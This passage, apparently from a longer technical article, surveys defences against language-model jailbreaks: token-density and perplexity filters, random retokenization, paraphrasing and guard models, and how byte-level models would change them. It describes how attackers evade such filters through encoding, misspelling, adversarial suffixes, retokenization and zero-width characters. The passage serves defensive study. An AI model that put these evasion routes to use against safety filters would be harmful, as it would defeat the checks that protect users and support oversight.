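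Numbers and program code are also likely to cause false alarms. In a list of two-digit numbers separated by commas, such as "12,47,83", each number and each comma is normally a separate token. A number and its comma are therefore three characters in two tokens, or 1.5 characters per token, which is lower than for text in the Caesar cipher. Code full of brackets, short variable names and random identifiers would also have few characters per token.

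#### Requests that stay above the threshold

A few altered words hardly change the average number of characters per token. Suppose a prompt has 400 characters and 90 tokens, or 4.4 characters per token. If an attacker misspells three words and this adds nine tokens, the average only falls to 4.0. To catch such cases, Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the test to a five-token window that moves through the prompt. This finds short encoded passages, but a long prompt has hundreds of windows, any of which could set off a false alarm. Harmful requests rewritten as mathematics or in the past tense would mostly pass because they consist largely of ordinary words and symbols.

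### Perplexity filters

An older approach measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it against a jailbreak that was new at the time, in which an automated search adds a string of 20 nonsensical tokens to a harmful request. They used perplexity, which for a prompt of *n* tokens is

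log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unaltered request in AdvBench, so that the filter would flag the nonsense and not the requests. It caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models. A second version that checked ten tokens at a time caught all of them.

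The first version also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the second 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects prompts outright. Attackers can also adapt by searching for strings that are both effective and unsurprising. Nearly all of these strings passed the first version, but only about 20% passed the second, and the attack became weaker. Jain and colleagues cautioned that better search methods might change these results.

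Perplexity was less useful against encoded requests. Zychlinski and Kainan tested it with three small models and found that the values for encoded and ordinary prompts overlapped. They could separate the two groups clearly only after adding the number of characters per token as a second measure.

One likely reason is that perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a code can be quite predictable without being readable. For example, if a tokenizer groups the digits of binary code in threes, each token is one of only eight combinations. Once a model has learned this pattern, its perplexity on the code is at most about 8, which would be low even for an ordinary prompt.

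### Random retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tried to disrupt the attack by splitting the prompt into unusual tokens, using BPE-dropout to skip 40% of the tokenizer's merges. The search chooses exact tokens, so they expected the nonsensical string to stop working when its tokens were broken up, while the model would still understand the rest of the prompt. The table shows how often three models gave a harmful answer.

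| Model | Attack, normal tokens | Attack, random cuts | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The attack became less effective on Vicuna and Guanaco but still worked about half the time. The defence did not help on Falcon, which answered most harmful requests anyway. The defence also made ordinary answers worse. In a standard comparison of answer quality, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%.

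The more important result has turned out to be the side effect on plain harmful requests: Vicuna answered nearly twice as many when their text was split into tokens at random. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to refuse properly tokenized requests and were worse at refusing others, and suggested using random splits during fine-tuning as a remedy. Two years later, Geh and colleagues used the same weakness as an attack, so a developer who splits every prompt at random would be partly helping attackers.

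Selective changes may be safer. GlitchPatch replaces only known glitch tokens, and this lowered the rate of unsafe output. Tokenizing a prompt again in the normal way also avoids raising that rate.

### What byte-level models would change

No study appears to have tested these defences on a byte-level model, so their fate has to be inferred from how they work.

Random retokenization wouldn't work on a byte-level model, because a text has only one sequence of bytes. A developer could instead vary BLT's patch boundaries at random, for example by slightly changing the entropy threshold for each prompt. This could harm ordinary answers, given how much accuracy Bolmo lost when 4% of its boundary decisions were wrong. It might also weaken refusals, as random cuts did.

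Defences that change the text would also work with byte-level models. Paraphrasing, for example, doesn't depend on how the main model reads text, so it would need no changes. Jain and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each prompt, which cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without any attack. It reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%.

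#### Replacing the token count

In a byte-level model, the number of characters per input symbol can't be used to detect encoded text, because it is 1 for both plain English and English in Base64. But a service can keep an ordinary tokenizer just for the filter, with the same thresholds. Today the count takes almost no extra computation, since the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway. With a byte-level model, tokenizing would be an extra step, though it would take little computation compared with running a guard model.

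BLT's own measurements might serve as a replacement. Its small entropy model already calculates the uncertainty *H*(*i*) at every byte, so a filter could use the average:

average entropy = (1/*n*) Σ *H*(*i*)

With the invented values from earlier sections, the average entropy is 1.68 bits for "We drank tea." and 2.19 bits for the version with two letters swapped. Encoded text that the small model can't decode should score higher still. Binary code would again be an exception, because each byte has only two likely values, which limits its entropy to about 1 bit. A filter would therefore need a lower limit as well as an upper one. Average entropy is closely related to perplexity, so the filter would probably also flag unusual but harmless text, as perplexity filters do.

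Average patch length is less dependable, because random characters can form many short patches or a few long ones, depending on the patching rule. Someone could also raise the average by adding repetitive text to a prompt.

#### The guard and the main model

Switching only the main model to bytes could make its guard less effective. If the main model became better at reading altered spelling while the guard still used tokens, the model could read more harmful requests that the guard could not. The developer would need to improve the guard at the same time. This seems feasible, since the Perspective model was small, fast and reliable enough for a public service. A byte-level guard could also protect a token-based model, so developers could use one without waiting for byte-level chatbots.

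Even with byte-level input, a guard could struggle to read some disguised text. Common zero-width characters take three bytes each, so placing one in every gap between the letters of a six-letter word turns 6 bytes into 21. The guard would still need training on such text, or a program that removes the characters first.

Ball and colleagues proved, assuming certain cryptographic puzzles exist, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. This limit applies however the filter reads its input. A filter that checks the model's answer avoids some of the problems that altered requests cause, because a model usually replies in standard spelling even when the request is misspelled. It loses this advantage if the request also asks for an encoded answer.
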